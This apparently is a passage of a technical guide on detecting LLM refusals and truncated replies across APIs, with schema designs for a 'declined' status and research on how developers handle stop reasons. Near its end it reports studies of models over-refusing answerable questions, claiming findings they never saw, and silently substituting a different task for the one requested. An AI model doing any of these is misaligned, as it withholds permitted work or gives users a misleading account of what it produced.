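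A developer who uses only Anthropic's products can still run into this problem, because the same refusal looks different in each. Cut down to the essential fields, three of the forms are:

```
Messages API:
  "stop_reason": "refusal"

Managed Agents (one possible form):
  "stop_reason": { "type": "end_turn" },
  "stop_details": { "type": "refusal" }

Message Batch:
  "result": {
    "type": "succeeded",
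    "message": { "stop_reason": "refusal" }
  }
```

In Managed Agents, the stop reason is an object with a `type`, so code that compares the whole object with the string `refusal` will never find a match. Checking both `type` and `stop_details` may not be enough either, because Anthropic's documentation doesn't rule out a refused turn with the type `end_turn` and null `stop_details`. The only sign of such a refusal would be that the agent hadn't done its work.

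Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, includes the stop reason in both successful and failed results, whereas a failed request to the Messages API has no stop reason. Code that skips the stop reason after an error would therefore work with the Messages API but might miss a refusal in the Agent SDK.

A Message Batch is a large set of requests that Anthropic processes in the background. It suits the shop, which doesn't need its 10,000 descriptions immediately. But Anthropic returns a refused item as `succeeded`, because `errored` is only for requests that failed. Code that simply saves every `succeeded` item and retries every `errored` one would save the refusals as descriptions, so the program has to check the stop reason inside each `succeeded` item.

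### Why an error dashboard shows nothing

Most companies watch their software through a dashboard that charts failed requests and sends an alert when the number rises. In the earlier example, 9,820 of the shop's 10,000 replies had a normal stop reason, and 120 of those were refusals written by the model. Suppose the other 180 were 80 classifier refusals and 100 truncated replies, and that the shop ran everything as one batch:

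| What the shop counts | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Failed requests | 0 |
| Batch items marked `errored` | 0 |
| Abnormal stop reasons | 180 |
| Abnormal stop reasons and all refusals in the text | 300 |

The error rate is zero, although 300 of the products (3%) have no usable description. A chart of stop reasons would show 180 of them, but finding the other 120 requires checking the text. The usual charts of speed and cost wouldn't reveal the problem either. A classifier refusal with no output may well arrive faster than a description, so the average response time could improve.

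Switching models can increase refusals without changing the error rate. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models and tells customers to treat refusals as a primary response path. The shop should therefore chart refusals separately for each model and compare the rates before and after a switch.

Conversely, if the shop moved from Anthropic's API to OpenRouter and its refusals began to arrive as errors, the error chart would jump even if the number of refused products stayed the same. Logging the provider's original value alongside the converted one lets the shop tell the two situations apart.

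The same confusion can affect research. By default, UK AISI's Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output and scores it. The score is typically zero, the same as for a failed attempt, so a researcher could conclude that a model lacks some hacking skill when a classifier had blocked the question.

Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` setting raises an error when there is a refusal. On its own, this stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal, so a researcher who wants to keep going needs a second setting that records failures and continues. Even then, if the agent under test runs in the same process as Inspect and its code catches every kind of exception, it will catch this one too, and the evaluation will continue as if there had been no error.

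### Testing an intermediary

The documentation leaves enough gaps that the shop should test any intermediary before relying on it:

1. Collect one raw response for each outcome: a complete answer, a classifier refusal, a refusal written by the model, OpenAI's `refusal` field, a truncated reply and a tool call. A limit of 10 tokens produces truncation easily. For the refusals, it is safer to use saved responses or the samples in the providers' documentation, because repeated prohibited requests could get the account suspended.
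2. Write a small local server that returns these responses, and set the intermediary to use it in place of the provider. Each test then starts from a response whose meaning the developer already knows.
3. Log the response at both ends, before any library has processed it and again when it reaches the application. Compare the HTTP status, stop reason, category, refusal text and any partial answer.
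4. Repeat the tests with streaming, with structured output and as a conversation of at least two turns. If the shop uses batches, test those as well.
5. Cut one stream off before its final event, and send one response with an invented stop reason. Neither should reach the application as a normal finish.

A hosted gateway such as OpenRouter may not let the shop substitute its own server. The developer then has to send live requests and compare `finish_reason` with `native_finish_reason` in the same response. Resending the request directly to the provider is a poorer comparison, because the model may answer once and refuse the next time. OpenRouter's debug option doesn't help, because it shows the request OpenRouter sent to the provider, not the provider's response.

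The saved responses take little space, so the shop can run the whole set again whenever it upgrades the gateway or changes the model.

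## Whether developers check, and what gets published when they do not

In January 2024, social media users began sharing screenshots of Amazon products whose names were refusals. OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, dates the case to January 12. Tangermann's *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, written for the news site Futurism, collects several examples. The right-hand column is a guess based on the wording.

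| Product | Text in the listing | What the seller may have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser | "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request it goes against OpenAI use policy" | Unclear |
| Hose | "I apologize, but I cannot complete this task it requires using trademarked brand names" | Text that mentions other companies' brands |
| Bamboo lounger | "Sorry but I can't provide the requested analysis it goes against OpenAI use policy" | Some kind of analysis |
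| Recliner | "I'm Unable to Assist with This Request it goes Against OpenAI use Policy" | Unclear |
| Six outdoor chairs | "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]" | A description, without saying what the product was |

The dresser's name continued with a sentence about the model's purpose and ended in "users-Brown". The listing also described two drawers, although the picture showed three. For the chairs, the model wrote a template with blanks instead of refusing, and nobody filled in the blanks.

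Amazon told Futurism that it requires third-party sellers to provide accurate listings, had removed the listings in question, and was improving its systems. Tangermann places the hose's refusal in the product description, but Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title* (2024) gives it as the title.

Tangermann also mentions a stream of posts on X that contain the same phrases. *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request*, an article in ChannelX, a trade publication for online sellers, found an eBay listing with a refusal in its title from a seller with 360,000 listings. That one title can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody has checked the seller's other listings or knows how many of them a model wrote.

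All four refusals in the table named OpenAI, so a search for that word before uploading would have caught them. A search for square brackets would have caught the chairs. These cases became famous because anyone could find them by typing the stock phrase into Amazon's search box. A refusal that named no company, or a listing that left out the dimensions without saying so, would have been much harder to find. The known cases are therefore probably a small and unusually visible part of the total.

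### How the refusals reached the listings

None of these reports shows how the text got from the model to the product page. A seller may have run a loop like the shop's. An employee may have asked ChatGPT for one name at a time and pasted the replies into a spreadsheet. Or the seller may have used a listing tool that calls a model, in which case the tool's developer received the API response and the seller saw only the text.

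ChannelX says sellers generate thousands of titles in bulk and publish them unchecked, but offers no evidence about these listings. Tangermann infers from the wording that the sellers used ChatGPT, but the text could equally have come from OpenAI's API. The company that listed the dresser also sold boat compasses and corn cob strippers, a mix that makes bulk generation plausible.

The best clue may be "-Brown", because software or a spreadsheet formula seems to have added the colour to whatever was in the name field. That suggests the listing was assembled automatically. It doesn't show that a program also requested the name, since a name pasted in by hand would have had the colour added in the same way.

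A seller using a chat window would have had no stop reason to check, and one using the API would probably have received no useful signal either. OpenAI didn't add its `refusal` field until seven months later, and Anthropic didn't add its `refusal` stop reason until 16 months later. A refusal written by the model would have arrived as a normal completion, as plain-text refusals still do. The listings are therefore good evidence that neither a person nor a program checked the text before it went on sale, but not that a developer ignored a signal.

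### What studies of code have counted

The closest research on whether developers read the signals is about code smells, which are coding habits that lower the quality of software without necessarily being bugs. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) searched 692 open-source projects for nine such habits in code that calls language models, and found at least one in 73.5% of the projects.

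The nine items on the list are missing schemas, missing limits, unset temperature (which controls how random the output is), unpinned model versions, missing system messages, unset reasoning effort, oversized images, conflicting sampling settings and calls that don't identify the model. The list doesn't include failing to read the stop reason, so a project could avoid all nine and still publish every refusal it received.

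The 73.5% is also less serious than it sounds, because the projects average about 247 source files each and one flagged line is enough to count a project as affected. The paper's summary gives the detector a precision of 91.3% (the share of its flags that are right) and a recall of 71.8% (the share of real cases that it finds), but the results section gives 85.5% and 76.9% for all the smells pooled together. The sample size is a little uncertain too, because the paper describes 500 newly collected projects plus 100 from an earlier study, minus 8 duplicates, which makes 592.

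*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study by the same group, gives figures for individual habits from a first version of the detector, run on 200 projects. The last column is an interpretation.

| Habit | Projects affected, of 200 | Connection with refusals and truncation |
|---|---|---|
| No Structured Output | 81 (40.5%) | The program expects fields but may receive an apology |
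| No explicit limits on tokens, time or retries | 76 (38.0%) | The program relies on defaults that may change |
| Temperature not set | 73 (36.5%) | Replies may vary more than the developer expects |
| Model version not pinned | 72 (36.0%) | Refusals may change when the provider updates the model |
| No system message | 69 (34.5%) | Little direct connection |

"No Structured Output" comes closest to this problem. It applies when a program parses a reply, or otherwise assumes it has a structure, without making the API enforce that structure. Mahmoudi and colleagues say this can cause truncated replies to be treated as successful, and they recommend validating results to handle refusals.

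But the 40.5% doesn't measure the share of projects that miss refusals. The shop's original loop wouldn't have this smell, because it saves prose and never parses it. A program that supplied a schema but never checked the `refusal` field would also seem clean, at least in the paper's example, where adding the schema is the whole fix. The figure also includes some false detections, since 16 of the 20 that the researchers checked by hand were right.

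The corrected example for missing limits caps the output at 256 tokens, but the code ends with the API call. A developer who copied it would make truncation more likely without adding any code to detect it. The example illustrates only the limit, so this isn't exactly an error, but code that sets a limit should also check the stop reason.

Older research has the same gap. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents, using the versions available on May 22, 2024. They identified 546 defects of 18 types, and 77% of the applications had more than three types.

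Three of those types are related to refusal and error signals. Output in a format that the software couldn't use affected 26 applications, weak error handling affected 10, and exceeding the model's context limit affected 85. The study doesn't include ignoring a stop reason among its 18 types, and it predates OpenAI's `refusal` field by about eleven weeks.

The three studies also overlap, because both code-smell studies reused the 100 applications that Shao and colleagues had collected. Those applications make up half of the smaller of their two samples. The studies' broad agreement that integration problems are common is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across three separate samples would be. All three looked only at open-source projects, which may not resemble an Amazon seller's private script.

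### Bugs that users reported

Bug reports show what happens after a program mishandles a model's reply, but only when somebody notices. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 reports from four projects. Two of these, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are agents that run on a developer's computer, and the other two, LangChain and CrewAI, are frameworks. The researchers kept 255 bugs that appeared only when the model gave a particular reply and the code handled it badly.

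Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 of the 255 bugs (42%). In these cases, the agent seemed to work normally and no warning appeared, but the result was wrong. Another 71 bugs crashed the session, 34 put an error message where the answer should have been, 33 made the agent retry in a loop, and 9 made it hang.

These are shares of reported bugs, and the researchers kept only reports that had attracted enough discussion. Silent errors may make up more than 42% of bugs in practice, because users are less likely to notice them than crashes and so less likely to report them.

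Twelve of the bugs began with an empty reply. Depending on the surrounding code, five produced an error message, four a crash and three a silent error. In one Gemini CLI report, the program dropped the user's latest prompt after an empty reply and carried on. A later version retried the request and, if every attempt failed, notified the user that the model hadn't responded.

In another report, the Codex agent wrote that it was continuing and would return when it had finished, but its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stopped unexpectedly, and a developer replied that little could be done except improve the model through training. The stop reason isn't known, but a program can notify a user that a run is over without any change to the model.

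Chen and colleagues have no category for refusals or for replies that hit the output limit, so the study can't show how many of the 255 bugs checking the stop reason would have prevented.

A few individual reports do involve these signals. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a team moving a chat application to OpenAI's newer interface streamed a reply and never received any visible text. The developers noticed that the stalled reply always used exactly 2,048 output tokens, and from this they worked out that reasoning had used up the default limit, although OpenAI also has a status and a reason for this outcome.

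Gemini CLI has had a similar problem, according to *The Finish Reason Your Code Never Inspects*, an essay for developers on tianpan.co. It describes an open report, "Silent termination when Gemini API output token limit is reached", in which the program returned truncated text with no notice that it was cut off. The essay attributes the fault to code that didn't check the finish reason, but this account is second-hand, so the explanation needs some caution.

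Reading the stop reason field doesn't always solve the problem. One open-source tool uses a model to grade other models' answers. It correctly warned that a content filter had cut off the grader's JSON, but the incomplete JSON remained, and a developer had to ask for code that handled every stop reason.

The essay on tianpan.co also suggests that developers skip the check because provider libraries make the text easy to access, tutorial code reads it directly, and nothing requires them to look at the field beside it. The essay compares this with early web programs that read a page's contents without checking the HTTP status.

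That seems plausible, but the essay gives examples and no counts. It also overstates what the stop reason covers, because it includes a polite refusal phrased as a normal completion among the outcomes the provider has already reported.

### Sample code that skips the check

The providers' own samples are one place where this habit could start. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs lists detectable refusals as a benefit of the feature. But an early sample in the Go programming language handles the response like this:

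```
if err != nil {
    panic(err)
}
fmt.Println(completion.Choices[0].Message.Content)
```

The first three lines halt the program if the request failed, and the last line prints the text. After a refusal, the program would probably print a blank line. If the shop saved the text instead of printing it, the product would get an empty description.

A TypeScript sample in the same guide is safer because it raises an error if the content is empty. This would stop most refusals from going further, although the only explanation in the error message is that the response contained no JSON.

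The guide mentions refusals and token limits in a later step on edge cases, which includes samples that check for a refusal. A developer who stops at the first working example and copies it will miss that step.

Anthropic's page on stop reasons tells developers to make a habit of checking the field. Its sample functions follow that advice to very different degrees:

| Sample function | Stop reasons it tests for | What it does with a classifier refusal |
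|---|---|---|
| `handle_response` | Tool calls, both kinds of truncation, pauses and refusals | Sends it to a separate branch |
| `handle_truncated_response` | Both kinds of truncation | Returns any text, or an empty string |
| `get_complete_response` | `max_tokens` | Returns the text collected so far |
| `get_max_possible_tokens` | Both kinds of truncation | Prints "natural completion" and returns any text |
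| `complete_tool_workflow` | `tool_use` | Returns the whole response |
| `handle_server_tool_conversation` | `pause_turn` | Returns the whole response |

The last two functions are less risky than they look because they return the whole response, so the calling code can still read the stop reason. The three above them return only a string, which doesn't include the stop reason.

`get_complete_response`, the function described earlier that continues a truncated reply, has the most misleading name of these. It also returns incomplete text if the reply fills the context window. If the shop used this function for its buying guides, the shop could reasonably assume from the name that every guide was finished.

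`get_max_possible_tokens` logs "natural completion" for every stop reason other than the two limits, so a developer who checked the logs after a refusal would find a message wrongly suggesting that the response had ended normally.

Even `handle_response`, the best of the group, ends with a branch that accepts any stop reason the earlier branches don't cover. If Anthropic added a new one, this code would treat those replies as normal answers until someone updated it.

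Some of these omissions are reasonable, because each sample demonstrates one feature and a full set of checks would obscure that feature. How many developers copy these functions into working software is also unknown. But most of the missing checks would take only a line or two, and leaving them out makes them look optional to readers.

### Researchers who do check

Some code does read the signals. Researchers who run thousands of requests have a strong reason to check them, because a missing answer can distort their results. Their papers show how many refusals and errors a developer who doesn't check could miss.

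*Same question, different history* (2026) compares models' answers in different languages. With default reasoning and a fixed output limit, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time, and MiniMax M2.7 about 80%. When the researchers switched off reasoning for both models and raised MiniMax's output limit, those rates rose to about 95% and 99%. At GLM-5.1's original rate, about 7,700 of the shop's 10,000 descriptions would have been empty or cut short. Short product descriptions might be completed more often, but the paper sensibly recommends a brief completion check for each model.

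Truncation can also be concentrated in one part of a job. In *LatentMD* (2026), which tests how models format code, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the 7,168-token limit in 12.3% of its replies. The rate was 26.1% for Go code and 2.2% for shell scripts. The other models stayed below 1%. A developer who tested only shell scripts, or only another model, could conclude that truncation was too rare to need handling.

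*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) describes a careful way to handle failed requests. MiniMax M2.5 returned empty text with the finish reason `length` for 27 of 1,500 requests, because its reasoning repeated one paragraph until it hit the provider's limit. The researchers reran those requests at a higher temperature. Twenty-five then finished, and they excluded the other two after three more failed attempts. They reported the failures and checked that dropping all 27 affected comparisons didn't change the direction or significance of any result. Their scoring code rejects replies that are empty, failed or truncated.

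These papers aren't a fair sample of research, let alone of commercial software, because a team that doesn't check for truncation can't report it. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found at least one of nine methodological problems in every paper. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the problems. The nine include truncated input, meaning a prompt too long for the model, but not truncated output or unread stop reasons.

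### How a study could count the checks

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have counted how often code reads the stop reason or the `refusal` field. Existing research suggests that one is feasible. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that might never end and reported 74 possible cases in 47 projects. A scan for unread stop reasons could use similar methods.

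The projects could come from GitHub, selected much as Chenail-Larcher and colleagues selected theirs. They required at least three stars (a rough measure of popularity), looked for signs that a project really used a language model, and favoured projects updated within the past year.

The researchers would then pick one model call at random from each project. Several calls from the same project would add little information, since they often share handling code. With 692 projects, the result would have a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points.

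For each call, the study would follow the response through the program and record what happens before the text is used:

| Grade | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Unread | Uses the text without reading any signal |
| Recorded | Logs the stop reason but uses the text anyway |
| Partly handled | Acts on truncation but not on refusals, or the reverse |
| Handled | Acts on both |

A search for `stop_reason` would miss programs whose provider or framework uses a different name for the field, and could count programs that log the field without acting on it. Calls with a schema need a separate count because the `refusal` field matters there too. A third count should cover programs that inspect the output text itself.

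The hardest part is code spread over several files. Many projects send every request through one shared function, and the check may be there, far from the line that uses the text. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had this problem because their detector examines one file at a time. They traced 60 of its 86 mistakes to values it couldn't follow through variables, helper functions or other files. A detector with the same weakness would report many stop reasons as unread when code in another file reads them.

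People would therefore have to grade a sample by hand. Seven people each labelled 55 files for code smells, and their labels agreed well. Labelling every line of all 692 projects would have taken more than 5,000 hours.

The sample would also make it possible to correct the detector's count. Suppose the detector flagged 600 of 1,000 calls as unread, with the pooled precision of 85.5% and recall of 76.9% from the code-smell study. About 513 of the flags would be right. Those would be 76.9% of the calls that were actually unread, so the true number would be about 667, or 66.7% of calls instead of 60%.

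A more direct test would be to run the programs against a local server like the one suggested earlier for testing gateways. The researchers could then see whether each program rejects a refusal or an incomplete answer, tries again, or saves it as a result. This would avoid the problem of scattered code, because it wouldn't matter which file contains the check. Each project would take much more work, since many need their own databases, accounts and settings, so perhaps 50 or 100 projects would be realistic.

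Neither method would cover private code, which probably includes whatever produced the Amazon listings. Companies could run the same scan on their own software and publish only the totals. For public websites, researchers could read a random sample of product pages in full instead of searching for "OpenAI". That would estimate the share of pages with an unusable description, including those without a stock phrase, but it wouldn't show whether a program or a person had put the text there.

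## Giving the model a place to decline outside the deliverable

Since providers don't flag every refusal, the shop's developer can use the prompt to tell the model how to report one in a place that the program checks before it publishes anything.

Such a signal can also cover more than safety. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a feature request on OpenAI's forum, a developer who extracts data from images wants the model to refuse when an image contains nothing to extract. OpenAI's `refusal` field is only for safety refusals. The shop needs a similar signal when a product's row has no dimensions.

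### A status beside the description

The most thorough design asks for structured output with a status and a text field that can be empty:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["complete", "partial", "declined"]
    },
    "description": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
  },
  "required": ["status", "description"],
  "additionalProperties": false
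}
```

The `enum` line lists the only values the model can choose. The prompt has to explain them: `partial` means that the text is usable but leaves out something the prompt asked for, and `declined` means that there is no description. If the model declines to describe the hunting knife, the reply should be:

```
{"status": "declined", "description": null}
```

This schema allows six combinations of status and text, and three of them make no sense. The model could return `complete` with no description, for instance, or `declined` with an apology in the description field. The program can reject these combinations, or the developer can rule them out by giving each outcome its own set of fields. OpenAI supports such alternatives through a keyword called `anyOf`, but requires the outermost level of the schema to be a single object. The alternatives therefore have to go one level down, here inside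 a field called `result`:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["complete", "partial"] },
            "description": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["status", "description"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
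        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["declined"] },
            "reason": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["missing_data", "safety", "other"]
            }
          },
          "required": ["status", "reason"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
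  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Once the model has chosen `declined`, it has no free-text field for an apology. The fixed reasons also let the shop count how many products lack data and how many raised a safety concern.

The order of the fields in the schema matters because the model fills them in that order. If the status comes first, the model may mark the description `complete` and then leave something out when writing it. Putting the status last means the model can base it on the finished text.

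Neither schema guarantees an accurate status. The model can still mark an apology `complete`, so the shop still needs some check of the text.

### A separate note

A simpler design keeps the description and adds a field for comments:

```
{
  "description": "This hunting knife has a 10 cm steel blade and a walnut handle.",
  "note": "I left out the section on preparing game."
}
```

This suits partial answers, because the note can explain exactly what is missing.

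However, a program can't easily tell a note that should stop publication, such as "I left out the safety warning", from a trivial one, such as "I used British spelling". If the program held back every description with a note, and the model wrote notes for a tenth of the products, an employee would have 1,000 to read. The prompt should therefore restrict notes to omissions and assumptions. It also shouldn't ask for the model's reasoning, because that request could trigger a refusal on Claude.

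### A "decline" tool

The shop could also keep asking for plain text and give the model a tool to call when it won't write the description. In OpenAI's format, the definition might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "decline_task",
  "description": "Call this instead of writing a description if you cannot or will not write one.",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
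      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The tool doesn't need to do anything. When the model calls it, the program records the reason and moves on to the next product.

Declining through a tool call is useful mainly because it changes the stop reason, for example to `tool_use` in Anthropic's API. A handler that publishes text only after a normal finish will therefore not publish the reply, even if it has no branch for declined tasks. Some intermediaries may mislabel tool calls as normal finishes, so checking for the call as well is safer.

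The model can also write text before it calls the tool, such as "I can't describe this product." Code that reads only the first text block would save that sentence.

A stricter version gives the model one tool for submitting the description and another for declining, and forbids replies in plain text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a similar example. A developer gives a coding assistant one function for answers and another for clarifying questions, and tells it never to reply in plain text. OpenAI counts a question sent through the function as correct and the same question in plain text as a violation.

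### A marker string

The last design needs no schema or tools. The prompt ends with "If you can't write the description, reply with only NO_DESCRIPTION", and the program compares each reply with NO_DESCRIPTION. The design works with any provider, and a gateway that renames stop reasons will still pass the text on.

The model has to reproduce the marker exactly, but models told to refuse with one fixed sentence have produced many variations of it. A model might also add text after the marker, as in "NO_DESCRIPTION. I'm sorry, but I can't help with this product." A test for an exact match would miss that refusal, so the program should search for the marker anywhere in the reply. A marker also can't easily show that the model completed only part of the task.

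| Design | What the program receives for a declined knife | What goes online if nobody checks | Can it report a partial answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status field | `declined` and no text | A blank description | Yes |
| Note field | A note and an empty description | A blank description | Yes, but a person has to read the note |
| Decline tool | A tool call with a reason | A blank, or any text before the call | Only if the prompt allows text and a call together |
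| Marker string | `NO_DESCRIPTION` | The marker | Not easily |

For the shop, a status field with a note beside it is probably the best choice, because the program can act on the status and an employee can read the note to find out the reason for it. The decline tool is a good alternative if the developer wants to keep plain-text replies.

### When a failure looks like a valid result

Marker strings and empty values can both cause the semipredicate problem, in which a function signals failure with a value that could also be a valid result, so the calling code can't tell the two apart. For example, if a division function returns 0 when the divisor is zero, that failure looks the same as the correct result of dividing 0 by 5.

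The problem hardly affects a marker that replaces an 80-word description, because no real description would be just the word `NO_DESCRIPTION`. It is more serious for short fields. If the program that reads suppliers' emails uses "Unknown" as the marker for a missing title, it will discard a novel called *Unknown*. A more unusual string would avoid this, but the model would have to copy it correctly.

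A marker is harder to choose for a numeric field. A price of 0 could mean that the model found no price or that the item is a free sample. A price of -1 can't be genuine, but a program that later averages all the prices will include it and produce a wrong result without raising an error.

Python's `find` function has the same flaw. It returns the position of one piece of text inside another, or -1 if the text isn't there. Suppose the shop uses it to cut notes off the end of descriptions:

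```
description = text[:text.find("Note:")]
```

This works only when there is a note. Otherwise, `find` returns -1, which Python treats as the position of the last character, so the line removes the final full stop from every description without a note.

Empty values are ambiguous too. If the shop adds an optional field for care instructions, an empty string there could mean that the product needs no special care or that the model declined to write the instructions. Using `null` instead doesn't help by itself, since a `null` price could mean that the email gave no price or that the model wouldn't process the email.

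A status field avoids the problem because it reports the failure separately from the result. For the care instructions, the developer could add the value `not_needed` so that an empty field would have only one meaning.

### A separate field or a notice in the text

A program can check a field with a single comparison, whatever language the model writes in, and the description contains only text meant for customers.

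The shop's program has to check the status, however. If it doesn't, a declined product gets a blank description, which is easy to find later. A partial answer is worse. If the model leaves the dilution ratio out of the insecticide description and marks the description `partial`, the program publishes it anyway, and customers see fluent text with no sign that anything is missing.

People can see a notice in the text without any special code. If an employee copies the description into a spreadsheet or sends it to a translator, the notice goes with it, but the status stays in the database. The Amazon refusals became known because shoppers could read them. Blank fields in the same listings would have revealed much less about what had gone wrong.

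Those listings also show that a notice written into the text may go on sale with the product. A notice can do more damage if another program reads the deliverable, because an English sentence in the middle of JSON or code will usually break it.

The shop can use both channels for partial answers:

```
{
  "status": "partial",
  "description": "This concentrate keeps common pests off roses. Dilute before use. [Dilution ratio missing]",
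  "note": "I left out the dilution ratio."
}
```

If the program checks the status, it sends the description to an employee, who can see where the gap is. If it doesn't, the bracket makes the page look careless, but the customer at least learns that the ratio is missing. The bracket is worth including for an insecticide, but it would do more harm than the omission in a side table description that lacks a sentence about style.

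If the model sends both, the employee has to delete the bracket before publishing, and the program should treat a description that contains one as partial even if the status is `complete`. When the model declines the whole task, it should leave the description empty and put the explanation in the note. For code and other machine-readable output, the field is the better place for every notice.

### What OpenAI tells its models

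In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that a model should refuse when it can't follow the requested format without breaking a more important rule. If the format offers a way to refuse, the model should use it. Otherwise, it should break the format and refuse in ordinary text.

In one example, the model is asked to answer YES or NO on whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. Either answer could disclose private information, so the model should reply with a sentence explaining that it can't answer.

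The shop's original loop gives the model no separate place to refuse, so a model that apologises in the description is doing what OpenAI intends. Adding a `declined` status changes the intended behaviour as well as the format, because the model then has a proper place to refuse.

OpenAI also wants a model that can't follow one instruction to make this explicit and then try to follow the rest. Since GPT-5, OpenAI's models have generally given a "safe completion" instead of a bare refusal, briefly explaining why they can't answer fully and providing as much safe help as they can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give September 12, 2025 as the date of the matching change to the Model Spec.

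The Model Spec is less clear about where the notice about partial work belongs. In one example, a user asks the model to rename variables in a file too long for the token limit. The model should announce the limit at the start of its reply, provide the first part and offer to continue. This is helpful in a conversation, but in the shop's loop the announcement would become part of the deliverable.

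Other rules discourage comments when a program will read the output. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks for type annotations in a short piece of code and wants only the code back. The code contains a probable bug, which the model should leave in place without comment, although it should mention the bug if the same request comes up in a chat. A shop that asks for "only the description" may therefore get no warning about an obvious mistake in the product data. A note field gives the model permission to report the mistake.

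In OpenAI's Model Spec, the preference for safe completion and the rules on output for programs are guidelines, the lowest level of authority, and developers can override them. An instruction such as "Put anything you left out in `note`, never in `description`" is therefore compatible with the spec.

Openness has an exception when a refusal would itself give away a secret, for example when someone names three chemicals to find out whether they make a weapon. OpenAI then prefers an answer that omits what the model knows, because "I can't help with that" would confirm the suspicion. A visible `declined` status could confirm it too, so if the shop used a status field in its chat assistant, the program should read the field but not show it to customers.

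OpenAI describes the Model Spec in a separate post as partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way perfectly. It updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so developers should check the current wording.

### Whether models use the option

Recent studies of related tasks suggest that models differ widely in how they decline, and that the wording of the instruction matters a lot.

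*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents that answer questions using a search tool. When the available documents didn't contain the answer, the tool returned a one-line refusal, and the researchers measured how often the agent then declined to answer. This differs slightly from the shop's situation, because the tool refuses first and the model only has to pass the refusal on.

| What the tool returned | How often the agents declined |
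|---|---|
| A soft warning | 29.2% |
| A bare refusal code | 79.5% |
| A refusal with an explanation | 83.7% |
| A direct instruction | 92.5% |

The figures for the bare code and the explanation are averages for Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B, the two agents that generally complied. The soft warning raised the rate by only 4.8 percentage points over an ordinary search tool. The shop's prompt should therefore probably read "If the dimensions are missing, set `status` to `declined`" instead of "You may decline if you are unsure."

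Even a clear refusal had little effect on some models. Search-R1, another of the agents, declined less than 1% of the time and responded to refusals by searching more. In 72% of the cases where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning mentioned a finding it had never seen. A stronger model isn't necessarily more compliant either, since Claude Opus 5.5 followed the tool's refusals no more often than Claude Sonnet 5.5.

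Those two Claude models were right on 39% of the questions that the documents couldn't answer, so answering anyway might be acceptable in a quiz. But the shop wouldn't want a model to fill in a table's height from memory, even if the guess was sometimes right.

Models can also decline too often. *RefusalBench* (2025) measured whether models that answer from supplied documents refuse when the information is flawed. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. At those rates, a model in the earlier example of 120 refusals and 9,700 good descriptions would miss about 5 refusals and leave more than 5,800 ordinary products without a description.

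The shop should see far fewer false refusals, because GPT-4o is an old model and describing a table is easier than judging flawed evidence. But the result shows why a low number of missed refusals doesn't prove that a status field works well.

The best model in one part of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4, had a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. On tasks with several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best score of any model on these tasks was 47.4%. A shop is therefore likely to get more reliable statuses if it gives the model a single row of product data instead of a folder of supplier documents.

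The reasons models give are even less reliable. GPT-4o was good at detecting that something was wrong, but identified the right type of problem only 54.1% of the time. If the shop's records show 40 products under `missing_data`, an employee should check a few before asking suppliers for more information.

A `partial` value may be especially important with models that tend to substitute a different task. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out an alternative in 67% of the replies in which it didn't comply, and offered one without carrying it out in 13%. If the only values are `complete` and `declined`, such a model might well write a guide to door locks when asked to describe lock picks, and mark it `complete`. The prompt should state that a different task doesn't count as `complete`.

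In the same study, implicit refusals, which never openly decline, made up 22% to 34% of the Qwen models' non-compliant replies, compared with 10% or less for most other models. None of these models had a status field to fill in, so it is unclear whether they would have used one to report such refusals.

Before processing the whole catalogue, the developer can measure false refusals by running the new prompt on products with complete data and no sensitive content, and counting how many the model declines. If it declines none of 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 products in 10,000. If it declines none of 1,000, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%, or 30 products in 10,000. The larger test would cost around ten cents at the lowest Haiku 5.5 price.

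A second set should contain products the model ought to decline or describe only in part, such as rows with the dimensions removed. Running both sets with two or three versions of the instruction would show which wording catches the bad rows without rejecting good ones.

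## Writing and testing the response handler

The order of the checks in a handler matters because some of them only work once others have passed. In this outline, the first line that applies decides the outcome:

```
HTTP error, or an error in the stream         -> failed
prompt blocked                                -> declined
stop reason is a known limit                  -> truncated
stop reason is a known refusal or filter      -> declined
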